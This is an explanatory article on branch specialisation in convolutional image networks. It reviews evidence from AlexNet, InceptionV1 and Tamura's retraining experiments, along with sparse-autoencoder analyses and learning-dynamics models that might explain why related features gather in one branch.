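# Branch specialisation in neural networks: do circuits explain how features are organised?

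## What are features, circuits and branches?

Branch specialisation occurs when related features gather in one branch of a neural network. A branch is a part of the network that computes in parallel with other parts and has no access to their intermediate results until the outputs join. Voss, Goh and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Branch Specialization* (2021), which studied networks that classify images. They proposed that the connections between features fall into groups even without branches, and that when a designer divides a layer into branches, the groups line up with them.

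The explanation comes from the circuits programme, an attempt to understand one image network neuron by neuron. The online journal Distill published the work from 2020 as a series of short articles, with a warning to treat them as early, exploratory research. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the programme among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

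### Layers, weights and filters

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces one number, its activation. To compute an activation in the next layer, the network multiplies the current layer's activations by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. This last step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). A neuron excites a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive, and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good, without anyone assigning a job to any particular neuron.

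Most image networks use convolutions. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small square patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each neuron produces a map of activations. The filter size is the width and height of this patch. With a 5×5 filter, the connection between an earlier neuron and a later one is a grid of 25 weights, one for each position in the patch. A 1×1 filter covers a single position, so it can only combine the activations of different neurons at that position.

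Most of the examples come from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). It has about 10,000 neurons, counting each convolutional neuron once rather than once per position.

### Features and the weights between them

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the circuits programme, defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number that varies with what is in the picture. The interesting features track a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A feature can correspond to one neuron or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0.

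A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Between two neurons the connecting weight is just an entry in the weight matrix W, where row i and column j hold the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Between two directions it is

n₁ W n₂ᵀ

where n₁ and n₂ are the rows of coefficients that define the directions, and ᵀ turns the second row into a column. The product adds up all the neuron-to-neuron weights, each multiplied by the shares of its two neurons in the two features.

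Whether a network's weights fall into groups can depend on what we take its features to be. For example, a network might have two layers of two neurons each, where each neuron connects to its counterpart in the next layer with weight 3 and to the other neuron with weight 1, so the rows of the weight matrix W are (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the features in both layers are a sum direction, (1, 1)/√2, and a difference direction, (1, −1)/√2, then the weight from sum to sum is ½(3 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 4, and the weight from difference to difference is ½(3 − 1 − 1 + 3) = 2. The weight from sum to difference is ½(3 − 1 + 1 − 3) = 0, and so is the weight from difference to sum. The features therefore form two circuits with no connection between them, at least before the ReLU, even though every neuron in the first layer connects to every neuron in the second.

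Olah and colleagues made three claims about all this:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously, as they can the features themselves.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the claim of universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. It described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. It reported a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image networks, but did not systematically compare the circuits.

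In their view, the study of circuits could survive even if the third claim, universality, were false. The explanation of branch specialisation depends more on that claim. If the same division appears in different networks because the same weights connect the same features, then something like universality has to hold, at least for those features.

The first claim is not settled either. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and tentatively favoured one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. Barez and colleagues now define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects it.

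### A worked circuit: the curve detector

Ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and fires less as the curve turns away from it. Brightness, texture and colour make little difference. Together the ten span the orientations, with some gaps. Olah and colleagues call such a set a family, meaning a group of neurons that detect small variations of the same thing.

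To test whether these neurons detect curves, one researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten neurons, without seeing the activations. Strong activations were associated with curves. But when the researchers weighted activations by both size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That may well be right, since many images labelled as having no curves turned out to contain faint ones, but a remainder that large leaves some room for a second function.

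The network computes these neurons mainly from cruder curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights between an early curve detector and a late one of the same orientation, and found strong positive weights along an arc that matches the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The late neuron's activation therefore rises when the early detector responds to a piece of curve in the right orientation at any point on the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. The next late detector in the family responds to a slightly rotated curve, and its whole pattern of weights is rotated too.

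These weights suggest why the late detectors are cleaner than the early ones. The early detectors have what *Curve Detectors* calls echoes, weak responses to curves that face the other way. When an image contains such a curve, the early detector for the late neuron's preferred orientation fires weakly, and the one for the opposite orientation fires strongly. The second subtracts more from the late neuron's input than the first adds, so the sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

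If this reading is correct, a person should be able to set working weights by hand, without any training. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, and their artificial neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm is evidently enough to detect curves. It is harder to show that the trained neurons do nothing else, because they also have many small weights whose role is unclear. The grids also simplify the network slightly, because they multiply together two successive steps, a 1×1 filter and a 5×5 filter, and leave out the ReLU between them.

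In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) searched InceptionV1's activations for small blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block represented curves of every orientation as a closed loop that winds through several dimensions. On their account, the separate curve neurons all read from this loop. A feature would then be a low-dimensional region rather than a single direction, and each of the ten curve detectors would capture part of it. Finding all ten in the same branch would be less surprising, because they would not have ended up there independently.

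### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Curve detectors are easy to interpret, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as much as possible, and got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

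One explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. In the standard example, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can recover which of the two is present as long as cars and dogs do not appear together, so no neuron has to be reserved for cars. Because mixed4c has a clean car neuron, it is hard to argue that the network simply failed to distinguish cars from dogs.

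A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, so it can represent many more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in small artificial networks, which they trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, which caused some interference between them, and the ReLU removed part of that interference.

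It is less clear how much of this carries over to large networks, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves open whether superposition is true or only a useful way to think. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when features lie at an angle to the neurons. The sum and difference directions above are an example, since two neurons represent two features and each neuron takes part in both.

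A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a layer's activations, for each input, as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set, each with its own direction. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the layers discussed here and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron detected, so counting neurons can miss features. A neuron that responded to two very different curves split mainly into a feature for each curve, plus a leftover double-curve feature that shrank as Gorton raised the penalty on active features.

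### Branches in AlexNet and InceptionV1

AlexNet is an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012. To train it efficiently on two graphics processors, they split its early layers into two halves, one for each processor. Both halves receive the image, but each second-layer neuron receives input only from first-layer neurons in its own half. The halves exchange results only after the second layer. The design therefore fixes at zero every weight in the matrix W between the first two layers that would connect one half to the other, and training determines the rest.

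InceptionV1 has nine blocks, each with four parallel paths. The paths differ in filter size, and one of them begins with pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. For the two blocks that matter most here, Szegedy and colleagues give these numbers of output neurons:

| Path | mixed3a | mixed3b |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 filter | 64 | 128 |
| 1×1 reduction, then 3×3 filter | 128 | 192 |
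| 1×1 reduction, then 5×5 filter | 32 | 96 |
| Pooling, then 1×1 filter | 32 | 64 |
| Whole layer | 256 | 480 |

At the end of the block, the network stacks the four outputs into one layer, and every path of the next block takes the whole layer as input. The paths are therefore strictly separate, but only within a block. On the 5×5 path of mixed3b, 32 reduction filters first combine the outputs of the 256 neurons of mixed3a, and the path's 96 output neurons take input only from those 32 filters. No neuron on another path receives the filters' output. The reduction is there to save computation, and it cuts the number of weights on the path from 614,400 (256 × 96 × 25) to about 85,000.

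Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process an image at several scales and then combine the results. They chose the filter sizes 1, 3 and 5 more for convenience than from necessity. Because the sizes differ, the paths are not interchangeable, unlike AlexNet's two halves, and if curves gather on the 5×5 path, the wide filter might be enough to explain it. Gorton assumed that a feature probably stays in the branch whose filter suits it best, and so trained each autoencoder for these two blocks on a single branch. That is a sensible shortcut, but autoencoders trained this way cannot reveal a feature that spreads across branches.

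In a layer without branches, a neuron's position doesn't matter. If you swap two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, so a given feature is equally likely to appear at any neuron. In AlexNet, you can still swap the two halves whole, but you can't swap a single first-layer neuron with one in the other half, because each would lose its connections to the second-layer neurons that use its output. Position therefore matters, but the design doesn't assign colour or edges to either half, and nothing in the training data indicates which half should detect which. This leaves open why the features in a branched layer are grouped by kind.

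## Where have features been found to sort themselves by branch?

### The two halves of AlexNet

The earliest observation is a brief remark in the 2012 paper on AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton printed pictures of the 96 filters in the network's first layer. These filters take the image directly as input, and each has a weight for red, green and blue at every position in an 11×11 patch, so its weights can be shown as a small colour picture. On one graphics processor, most of the filters were Gabor filters, which are black-and-white stripes at various angles that detect edges. On the other processor, most were soft blobs of colour.

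The paper described the first group as "largely color-agnostic" and the second as "largely color-specific". It reported that this "kind of specialization occurs during every run", although different starting weights could change which processor got the colour filters. The paper gave neither the number of runs nor any measure of how sharp the division was, so the remark is hard to weigh as evidence.

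It also covers only the first layer. A second-layer neuron takes input from dozens of filters instead of three colours, so you can't tell what it detects from a picture of its weights. *Branch Specialization* instead used feature visualisation, which generates an image that excites a neuron as much as possible, and found the same division in the second layer. This is not fully independent evidence, because a second-layer neuron receives input only from the first layer of its own half. If that layer has hardly any colour filters, the second layer can hardly detect colour.

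Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, counted how often the division returns. The experiment used 16 versions of AlexNet, each with two equal branches that stay separate through all five convolutional layers. Every network started from new random weights, and some also differed in learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or batch size (how many images go into a step). To measure a filter's colour selectivity, Tamura calculated the correlation between its weights for each pair of colours, took the lowest of the three values, r, and defined

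colour index = 0.5 − 0.5r

A filter with the same weights for red, green and blue has r = 1 and an index of 0. A filter with exactly opposite weights for two of the colours has r = −1 and an index of 1.

In one network the median index was 0.46 in one branch and 0.005 in the other. Colour selectivity differed between the branches in 12 of the 16 networks, by a test that random placement would pass about one time in a hundred. Orientation selectivity differed in ten, and preferred frequency (the fineness of the stripes a filter responds to) also differed in ten. All three differed in eight networks, and in each of these one branch had colourful, coarse filters with little preference for any orientation, while the other had colourless, finer filters with a strong preference.

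The division returns far more often than chance would allow, but not in every run, at least with this design. In one of the four exceptions, the medians were 0.007 and 0.019, both close to zero. Tamura's networks were less accurate than the original AlexNet, which might matter, although accuracy was unrelated to the sharpness of the division across the 16 networks. Smaller batches tended to go with a sharper division, but networks with the same batch size still varied a lot.

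For the later layers, Tamura generated the image that most excites each neuron and measured how colourful it was. The branches differed in 15 of the 16 networks at the second and third layers, and in all 16 at the fourth and fifth. Some of this difference must carry over from the first layer, since networks with a larger colour difference there also had a larger one later (correlations ran from 0.61 to 0.80). But the division can evidently also form later, because the exception with medians of 0.007 and 0.019 barely had one in the first layer and still had a clearly more colourful branch from the second layer onwards.

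Tamura then deleted one branch at a time by setting its final output to zero. In one network, the top five predictions included the correct class for 52 per cent of images before the deletion and for 22 or 29 per cent after it, depending on the branch. In 13 of the 16 networks, the choice of branch also affected how much the recognition of animals worsened relative to that of objects. Recognition of animals tended to worsen more when the deleted branch had the more colourful filters. The branches therefore differ in what they contribute to the network's answers as well as in how their filters look.

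Other designs gave similar results, though Tamura trained only one network of each. Two-branch versions of VGG11 and ResNet26, two later image networks, separated colour from edges, although the difference in VGG11 was slight (medians of 0.001 and 0.022). In an AlexNet with three branches, the colour filters were in one branch, and the edge detectors split into a finer and a coarser group.

With only two branches, it's hard to tell whether related features gather in general or whether colour is a special case. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided the first layer into 32 branches of two filters each, which merge in pairs from layer to layer until two branches remain. Tamura again trained 16 networks, and in all of them the similarity between two filters depended on how soon their branches merged. Filters in the same branch had more similar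 degrees of colour and orientation selectivity than filters whose outputs first met in the third layer or later. The effect was less consistent for the particular orientation or hue that the filters responded to, appearing in 11 networks for orientation and eight for hue.

Two filters in the same branch were usually distinct. One pair detected nearly vertical edges, with preferred angles less than half a degree apart, but the light stripes of one lay roughly where the other had dark stripes. Their responses to 1,000 photographs were quite different. A later neuron could use such a pair to detect a vertical edge whichever side is dark. In this case at least, the branch grouped variants of one feature, much like a feature family.

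Merging the branches doesn't seem to be the cause. When Tamura kept all 32 branches separate until the end, filters in the same branch still had similar colour selectivity in all eight networks, and similar orientation selectivity in four. But these networks are a poorer test because many of their filters never developed any pattern.

### Colour and curves in InceptionV1

The division is easy to see in AlexNet, but most of InceptionV1's neurons are too deep for anyone to read their function from a picture of the weights. Chris Olah first noticed the pattern in InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues, who include Olah, credit the discovery to an early version of Microscope, a tool that made it easy to browse a layer's neurons.

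They then counted two groups of neurons:

- Nine neurons in layer mixed3a distinguish colour from black and white. All nine are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.
- Thirty neurons in layer mixed3b detect curves or shapes related to curves, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in that layer's 5×5 branch, which has 96 of its 480 neurons.

These counts show that each group stays within one branch, but each branch also contains other features. The nine detectors make up only 28 per cent of their branch, and the 30 curve-related neurons make up 31 per cent of theirs. According to *Branch Specialization*, the rest of the mixed3b branch includes a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with curves.

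How likely are such counts if features fall into branches at random? The first of the nine detectors has 32 chances in 256 of landing in the 5×5 branch. If it does, 31 places remain there out of 255 in the layer, so the second has 31 chances in 255, and so on down to the ninth:

32/256 × 31/255 × 30/254 × 29/253 × 28/252 × 27/251 × 26/250 × 25/249 × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

This is about 2.5 in a billion. For the curves, the same calculation has 30 factors, from 96/480 down to 67/451, and gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³. Voss and colleagues state the results as upper limits of one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰.

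Both figures overstate the case because neither the group nor the branch was chosen in advance, and the neurons did not end up in branches independently of one another.

Researchers grouped the neurons by inspecting them, which required judgement in borderline cases. If they had used a neuron's branch to decide whether it belonged in a group, the calculation would be meaningless, because any nine neurons picked from one branch will all be in that branch. Nothing suggests that this happened enough to invalidate the calculation, and a few errors would not change the conclusion. Suppose the researchers had missed two more detectors of the same kind in other branches of mixed3a. Nine of the eleven would then be in the same branch, and the chance of at least nine would still be only about one in nine million. "Curve-related" is a looser category than "curve detector", so the boundary matters more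 there, but the probability is also much lower to begin with.

The authors also picked out the 5×5 branch because it was striking, but that selection alone can't explain the result. InceptionV1 has 36 branches in its nine blocks, and a person browsing them could notice many different feature groups. If there are 100 such groups, which seems generous, there are 3,600 combinations of group and branch. Searching all of them raises the chance of finding something this rare by a factor of 3,600 at most, to about one in 110,000.

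Dependence between the neurons is a more serious problem. All 96 neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b take their input from the same 32 reduction filters, so if those filters pass on what is needed to detect one curve, they probably pass on much of what is needed to detect another. The odds of a chance grouping therefore depend on how many independent blocks the neurons formed, which nobody knows. If the nine colour detectors of mixed3a always stayed together as one block, the chance of finding them all in the 5×5 branch would be 32/256, or one in eight. If they formed three independent blocks of three, it would be about one in 500. If the curve detectors formed a single block, the chance of finding them all in their branch would be one in five.

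The counts are still good evidence that these features were not placed at random, and features staying together is what branch specialisation means. But the tiny probabilities are very weak evidence about whether the curves would gather in the same branch if InceptionV1 were trained again, because the whole network is a single trial for that question. Tamura's experiments are better evidence on this point, even though their probabilities look much less impressive, because each of the 16 networks was trained from scratch. Filter size could also still explain why the curves gathered.

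### Weak and uncounted cases

Voss and colleagues also looked for specialisation in the later layers that AlexNet splits. They found no overall division. There seemed to be dozens of small clusters of neurons, each assigned to one half or the other, but they wrote that it was hard to be sure they weren't "just seeing patterns in noise". Their caution is justified, because four unrelated neurons have a one in eight chance of all being in the same half. Among 40 clusters of four, about five would look perfectly sorted by accident.

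For the later layers, these results are weaker than Tamura's, where colour divided the branches in nearly every network. The networks' designs could explain the difference. AlexNet's two halves exchange results after the second layer, so a colour neuron in a later layer can form in either half, whereas Tamura's branches exchange nothing until after the last convolutional layer.

The clear cases in later layers tend to be in branches that make up a small fraction of their layer. Voss and colleagues suggest that a small branch can specialise in a small subset of the layer's features, which makes the pattern easy to see. If the nine colour detectors had gathered in mixed3a's 128-neuron 3×3 branch instead, the probability of this happening by chance would have been about one in 600. They would have made up only 7 per cent of the branch, so someone browsing the neurons could easily have missed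 them. Larger branches may therefore be just as specialised without anyone having noticed. However, the pooling branch is as small as the 5×5 branch in mixed3a and smaller in mixed3b, and the article doesn't describe any specialisation in the pooling branch.

Much of what *Branch Specialization* reports has no count behind it:

| Observation | Support in the article |
|---|---|
| Nine of nine black-and-white-versus-colour detectors in one branch of mixed3a | Count |
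| Thirty of 30 curve-related neurons in one branch of mixed3b | Count |
| 3D geometry and complex shapes in the 5×5 branch of mixed4a | Impression, without a full classification of the layer |
| AlexNet's first-layer division returns after retraining, in other architectures, and with photographs of places | Stated, without the number of runs |
| Specialised residual blocks in very deep networks | Stated, without figures |
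| Branches for curves in other networks | Called anecdotal |

A residual block adds its output to a running total instead of replacing the previous layer's output. Later blocks can read what earlier ones have added, so the blocks are not strictly parallel, but information can also bypass any of them. The authors argue that this lets the blocks act to some extent as branches, and they report that blocks in networks as deep as ResNet-152, which has 152 layers, typically specialise. They give no figures, so it's hard to judge how strong this effect is. They also report that branches specialising in curves are quite common, but the only one they examined carefully is in mixed3b.

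### Features that span several branches

All these counts treat each neuron as one feature. Each neuron in InceptionV1 lies in exactly one branch, so a feature that corresponds to a single neuron does too. But if a feature is a direction in activation space, it can combine neurons from different branches, and counting neurons can't reveal this, however carefully researchers label them.

When training autoencoders on single branches, Gorton had assumed that this hardly happens. To check, Gorton later trained a single autoencoder on all 480 neurons of mixed3b. For each feature it learned, Gorton ignored the neurons with negative weights and measured how much of the remaining direction lay in the 5×5 branch.

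The assumption was wrong. No feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and others had almost none. Many were in between, and Gorton concluded that these should probably count as spread across branches, although there is no obvious threshold for calling a feature local. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, which agrees with the earlier count.

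The 5×5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons in mixed3b, so if the share is a simple sum of weights, a feature spread evenly across the layer would have a share of 20 per cent. If the share is a ratio of lengths, an even spread gives √(96/480), or about 45 per cent, because the length of a direction grows with the square root of the number of equal coefficients. A share of 80 per cent is well above both baselines and a share near zero is well below both, so the features of mixed3b are not distributed evenly. A feature at 40 per cent leans towards the 5×5 branch by the first measure but slightly away from it by the second.

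Gorton calls the spreading of features cross-branch superposition because the features share neurons in different branches. The branches don't need to exchange results, since they all take their input from mixed3a. Neurons in different branches can therefore respond to the same curve independently, and the next block receives all their outputs together.

Gorton's result is compatible with the count of 30 out of 30 because the count covers only neurons that a person would label as curve-related. Those neurons can all be in the 5×5 branch while other neurons, which mainly detect something else, also respond a little to curves. The autoencoder includes these small contributions.

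It's less clear that the parts of the feature outside the 5×5 branch matter. If a line detector in the 3×3 branch usually fires when a curve is present, the autoencoder may give it a weight in the curve feature, even if no later neuron uses it to recognise curves. The 80 per cent could therefore understate how much of the curve computation happens in the 5×5 branch. Ablating the parts outside that branch could help to settle this by showing whether the later neurons that depend on curves still respond correctly.

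For more widely spread features, the same explanation would require a lot of coincidental firing, so it seems more likely that the network really represents some of them across branches.

Gorton also made preliminary measurements in two later layers. In mixed4e, the pattern looked similar to mixed3b. In mixed5b, the last layer with branches, a small fraction of the features were very concentrated in the 5×5 branch, and most were more spread across the branches. Gorton didn't identify the concentrated features, but suggested that they might be a form of specialisation that isn't visible in single neurons because of superposition.

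### Animals in the later layers

Layers mixed4a to mixed4e lie between those two stages. Nobody had sorted their neurons into groups, as researchers had for the early layers, because many of them are polysemantic. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on each of the five layers as a whole, because Gorton had shown that single-branch autoencoders miss features.

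A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Bozoukov used k = 32 and 16 times as many features as neurons, which gives 8,448 features for the 528 neurons of mixed4d. The autoencoder used the same weights to detect a feature and to reconstruct the activations from it, which reduces the number of dead features (those that rarely activate). Bozoukov trained on about a billion activation vectors per layer, taken from the ten positions in each photograph with the strongest activations. This saves computation by leaving out most of the background, but it may under-represent features of plain backgrounds.

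Bozoukov then looked at the images that activated individual features and measured how much of each feature lay in a given branch. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a had features for complex geometric shapes, as *Branch Specialization* had suggested. The examples from the same branch of mixed4b were animals in particular positions, such as facing left or on the right side of the picture. Mixed4c had a mixture of these and more general animal features. The features in mixed4d and mixed4e were specific to certain species or breeds of dog. Colour features in mixed4d lay largely in the 1×1 branch.

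For animal-part features in mixed4d, the share in the 5×5 branch was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Bozoukov takes this as a sign that the branch specialises in animals, but does not give the share expected by chance. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 neurons in Szegedy and colleagues' design. If the share is a simple sum of weights, an even spread would give 0.12, and the observed shares would be three to five times as high. If it is a ratio of lengths, an even spread would give 0.35, and the lower end of the observed range would be only slightly above chance. It could well be a ratio of lengths, because Bozoukov describes it as a part of the feature's total norm, which usually means length. Even if it is a sum of weights, about half of a typical animal-part feature lies outside the branch.

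The choice of examples is also a problem. Bozoukov doesn't classify all the features in any branch, and says that the examples are enough to show a general trend. But animals are common in this network's training data. Tamura sorted the same 1,000 classes of photographs and found that 398 were animate. A later layer will therefore have many animal features, and almost any branch would contain several of them. To show specialisation, one would have to compare the proportion of animal features in the 5×5 branch with the proportion in the other three.

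Bozoukov also claims that similar features gather in branches of the same filter size from one layer to the next. The main evidence is a single circuit. Two features in mixed4b, for animals facing left and right, feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which in turn feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. All of them draw more on neurons in the 5×5 branches than in any other branch, although the share for the mixed4c feature is only around 40 per cent. The architecture doesn't force such chains to stay within branches of one size, so it would be interesting if most did, but one selected circuit can't establish that. Bozoukov also drew two-dimensional maps of the features in the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, and animal features formed a ring around the others in both. Such maps distort distances, so the resemblance is suggestive at most.

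Colour complicates any general rule that similar features stay with one filter size. The detectors that separate colour from black and white are in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, while the colour features of mixed4d are mainly in the 1×1 branch. However, the two groups may not detect quite the same thing.

The evidence for sorting by branch is therefore uneven. It is strongest for colour in the first layer, where the division reappeared in most of Tamura's retrained networks. In the hidden layers of InceptionV1, the evidence is most secure for the curves of mixed3b, because a count of neurons and an autoencoder trained on the whole layer point to the same branch. The evidence for the colour detectors of mixed3a rests on the neuron count alone, and the animal features of the later layers still lack a comparison with chance. The autoencoders rule out, at least for mixed3b, an arrangement in which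 every feature belongs to one branch. Any explanation has to account for features that are concentrated in one branch to different degrees, including many that are hardly concentrated at all.

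## Why would the same division appear again and again?

Voss and colleagues have one idea about why features gather in branches, and another about why they do so in the same way each time. The second is the circuits explanation, which they present as a tempting hypothesis. It amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Networks trained on similar tasks form many of the same features, whether or not their layers have branches.
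2. When the same features form, similar weights form between them.
3. Those weights fall into groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.
4. A layer with branches loses least if the split between the branches follows the weak links.

If all four are true, the features should divide into the same groups in every network, although a given group may end up in a different branch each time.

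The paper states the first two premises almost in these words. Both branched and unbranched networks have edge and colour detectors in their first layer, and if the features are the same, "presumably the same weights exist between them". The third premise is the one the paper tried to test. The fourth is implicit in its remark that, if you have to cut a network into pieces that can hardly communicate, it makes sense to keep similar features together, because they probably need to share more information.

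The second premise doesn't follow from the first. A network could build a curve detector from smaller curve detectors or directly from short lines, although Olah and colleagues also thought it natural that analogous features would connect in the same ways. The premise also can't hold exactly for a branched network, because the design sets every weight between the branches to zero. The argument requires only that the strong weights be similar, which has to be tested by comparing networks directly.

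The fourth premise has a different gap, because it compares finished networks. AlexNet had two halves from the first training step, when its weights were random and it had no features to sort. Even if one arrangement is clearly the best, something in the training process has to lead the network to it.

### The feedback loop

*Branch Specialization* suggests a positive feedback loop between the earlier and later parts of a branch, and presents this as an intuition. Suppose one half of AlexNet happens to start with slightly more colour detection in its first layer. A second-layer neuron in that half can then reduce the network's errors more easily by detecting something colourful, so training moves its weights in that direction. Once the second layer uses colour, a first-layer neuron in the same half becomes more useful if it detects colour too.

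Suppose a single feature passes through a branch along a chain of three weights, each equal to w. The first connects the image to the first layer, the second connects the first layer to the second, and the third connects the second layer to the rest of the network. The branch then contributes w³ to the output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the error. That effect is proportional to the product of the other two weights, w², so if all three weights are twice as large, each grows four times as fast.

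Suppose two branches start with weights of 0.11 and 0.10, and training stops when their contributions add up to 1. The first branch starts with 57 per cent of the combined contribution and, if the training steps are very small, ends with 87 per cent. With a chain of only two weights, each weight grows in proportion to w, so the ratio between the branches stays the same and the first branch keeps its initial 55 per cent.

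In this simple model, a branch needs at least two layers of its own for the loop to work. AlexNet's halves have two before they first exchange results, as do the 5×5 paths of InceptionV1 (the reduction filters and the output neurons). The 1×1 and pooling paths have only one. This fits the pooling paths, where no specialisation has been reported, but not the colour features that Bozoukov found mainly in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d. Perhaps they formed there because the other paths had specialised in something else, or because colour doesn't need a wide filter.

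Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) analysed this kind of competition mathematically in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. Their networks are linear, so they have no steps such as the ReLU, and their parallel pathways don't meet until the output. In one set of simulations, they trained two pathways to associate eight inputs with 15 properties. A feature here is a pattern in the training data that links certain inputs with certain properties. With two weight matrices per pathway, the pathways shared the features roughly evenly. With three or four, the sharing became uneven, and with seven, each of the strongest features was largely in one pathway. The general trend was the same when they added the ReLU.

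An early disadvantage can also have a lasting effect. In a similar two-pathway model, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) showed that a temporary deficit in one pathway early in training leads the other to learn more of the feature. The effect was larger in models with deeper pathways, which ranged from two layers to 13.

These models support only half of the proposed loop, because they explain why a feature ends up in one branch but not why related features end up in the same one. In the linear model, each feature competes separately, and when Shi and colleagues changed the random starting weights, the features landed in different pathways. They also point out that separate features need not end up in different pathways. If nine colour features each settled at random in one of two branches, all nine would end up together in only one network in 256 on average.

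The most natural explanation for why related features group together is that later features need several of them at once. A curve detector needs lines at several angles, so another line detector is more useful in a branch that already has some than in one full of colour detectors. The number of neurons is also limited, so the features that a branch gains leave less room for others. Both effects are plausible, but the linear model includes neither, because its features don't depend on one another and its layers are wide.

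However, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that large training steps can undo the concentration. This happens because large steps overshoot a solution if the error curves upwards too strongly around it. The network can't settle at a solution if this curvature, called sharpness, is greater than 2 divided by the step size.

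Among the solutions they compared, those with a feature entirely in one pathway were the sharpest. Spreading the feature evenly over H pathways, each with L weight matrices, multiplies the sharpness by

H^(2/L − 1)

For two pathways with three matrices each, this is about 0.79, and with 20 matrices each it is about 0.54. In the experiments, one pathway first took over the feature, as the theory for small steps predicts. If the steps were large enough, the solution then became unstable, and oscillations moved part of the feature back into the other pathway. The same thing happened in a small nonlinear network.

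AlexNet and most of Tamura's networks did specialise, so this effect evidently doesn't prevent specialisation with ordinary training settings. The effect reaches the strongest features first, and for pathways as short as AlexNet's, the range of step sizes between the start of rebalancing and an even spread is fairly narrow. But because of this effect, the loop doesn't guarantee a clean division. It might also be one reason Gorton found so many features spread across the branches of InceptionV1, although that is only a guess.

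### What a bad split would cost

The loop makes features gather, but it doesn't determine which features gather with which. For that, the explanation relies on the weights. Take a first layer with two edge features and two colour features, which feed a second layer with two features based mainly on edges and two based mainly on colour. The table gives the absolute value of each weight, so a strong inhibitory link counts as much as a strong excitatory one:

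| | Edge-based 1 | Edge-based 2 | Colour-based 1 | Colour-based 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Edge 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Colour 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Colour 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The weights add up to 7.2. Splitting both layers into two equal branches removes every weight that crosses between them. If one branch has the edge and edge-based features and the other has the colour and colour-based features, the split removes eight weights of 0.1, which is 0.8 in total, or 11 per cent. If one branch has the first feature of each kind and the other has the second, it removes 3.6, or 50 per cent. Most other mixed splits remove between 47 and 53 per cent. The worst split puts the edge features with the colour-based ones and the colour features with the edge-based ones, which removes 89 per cent.

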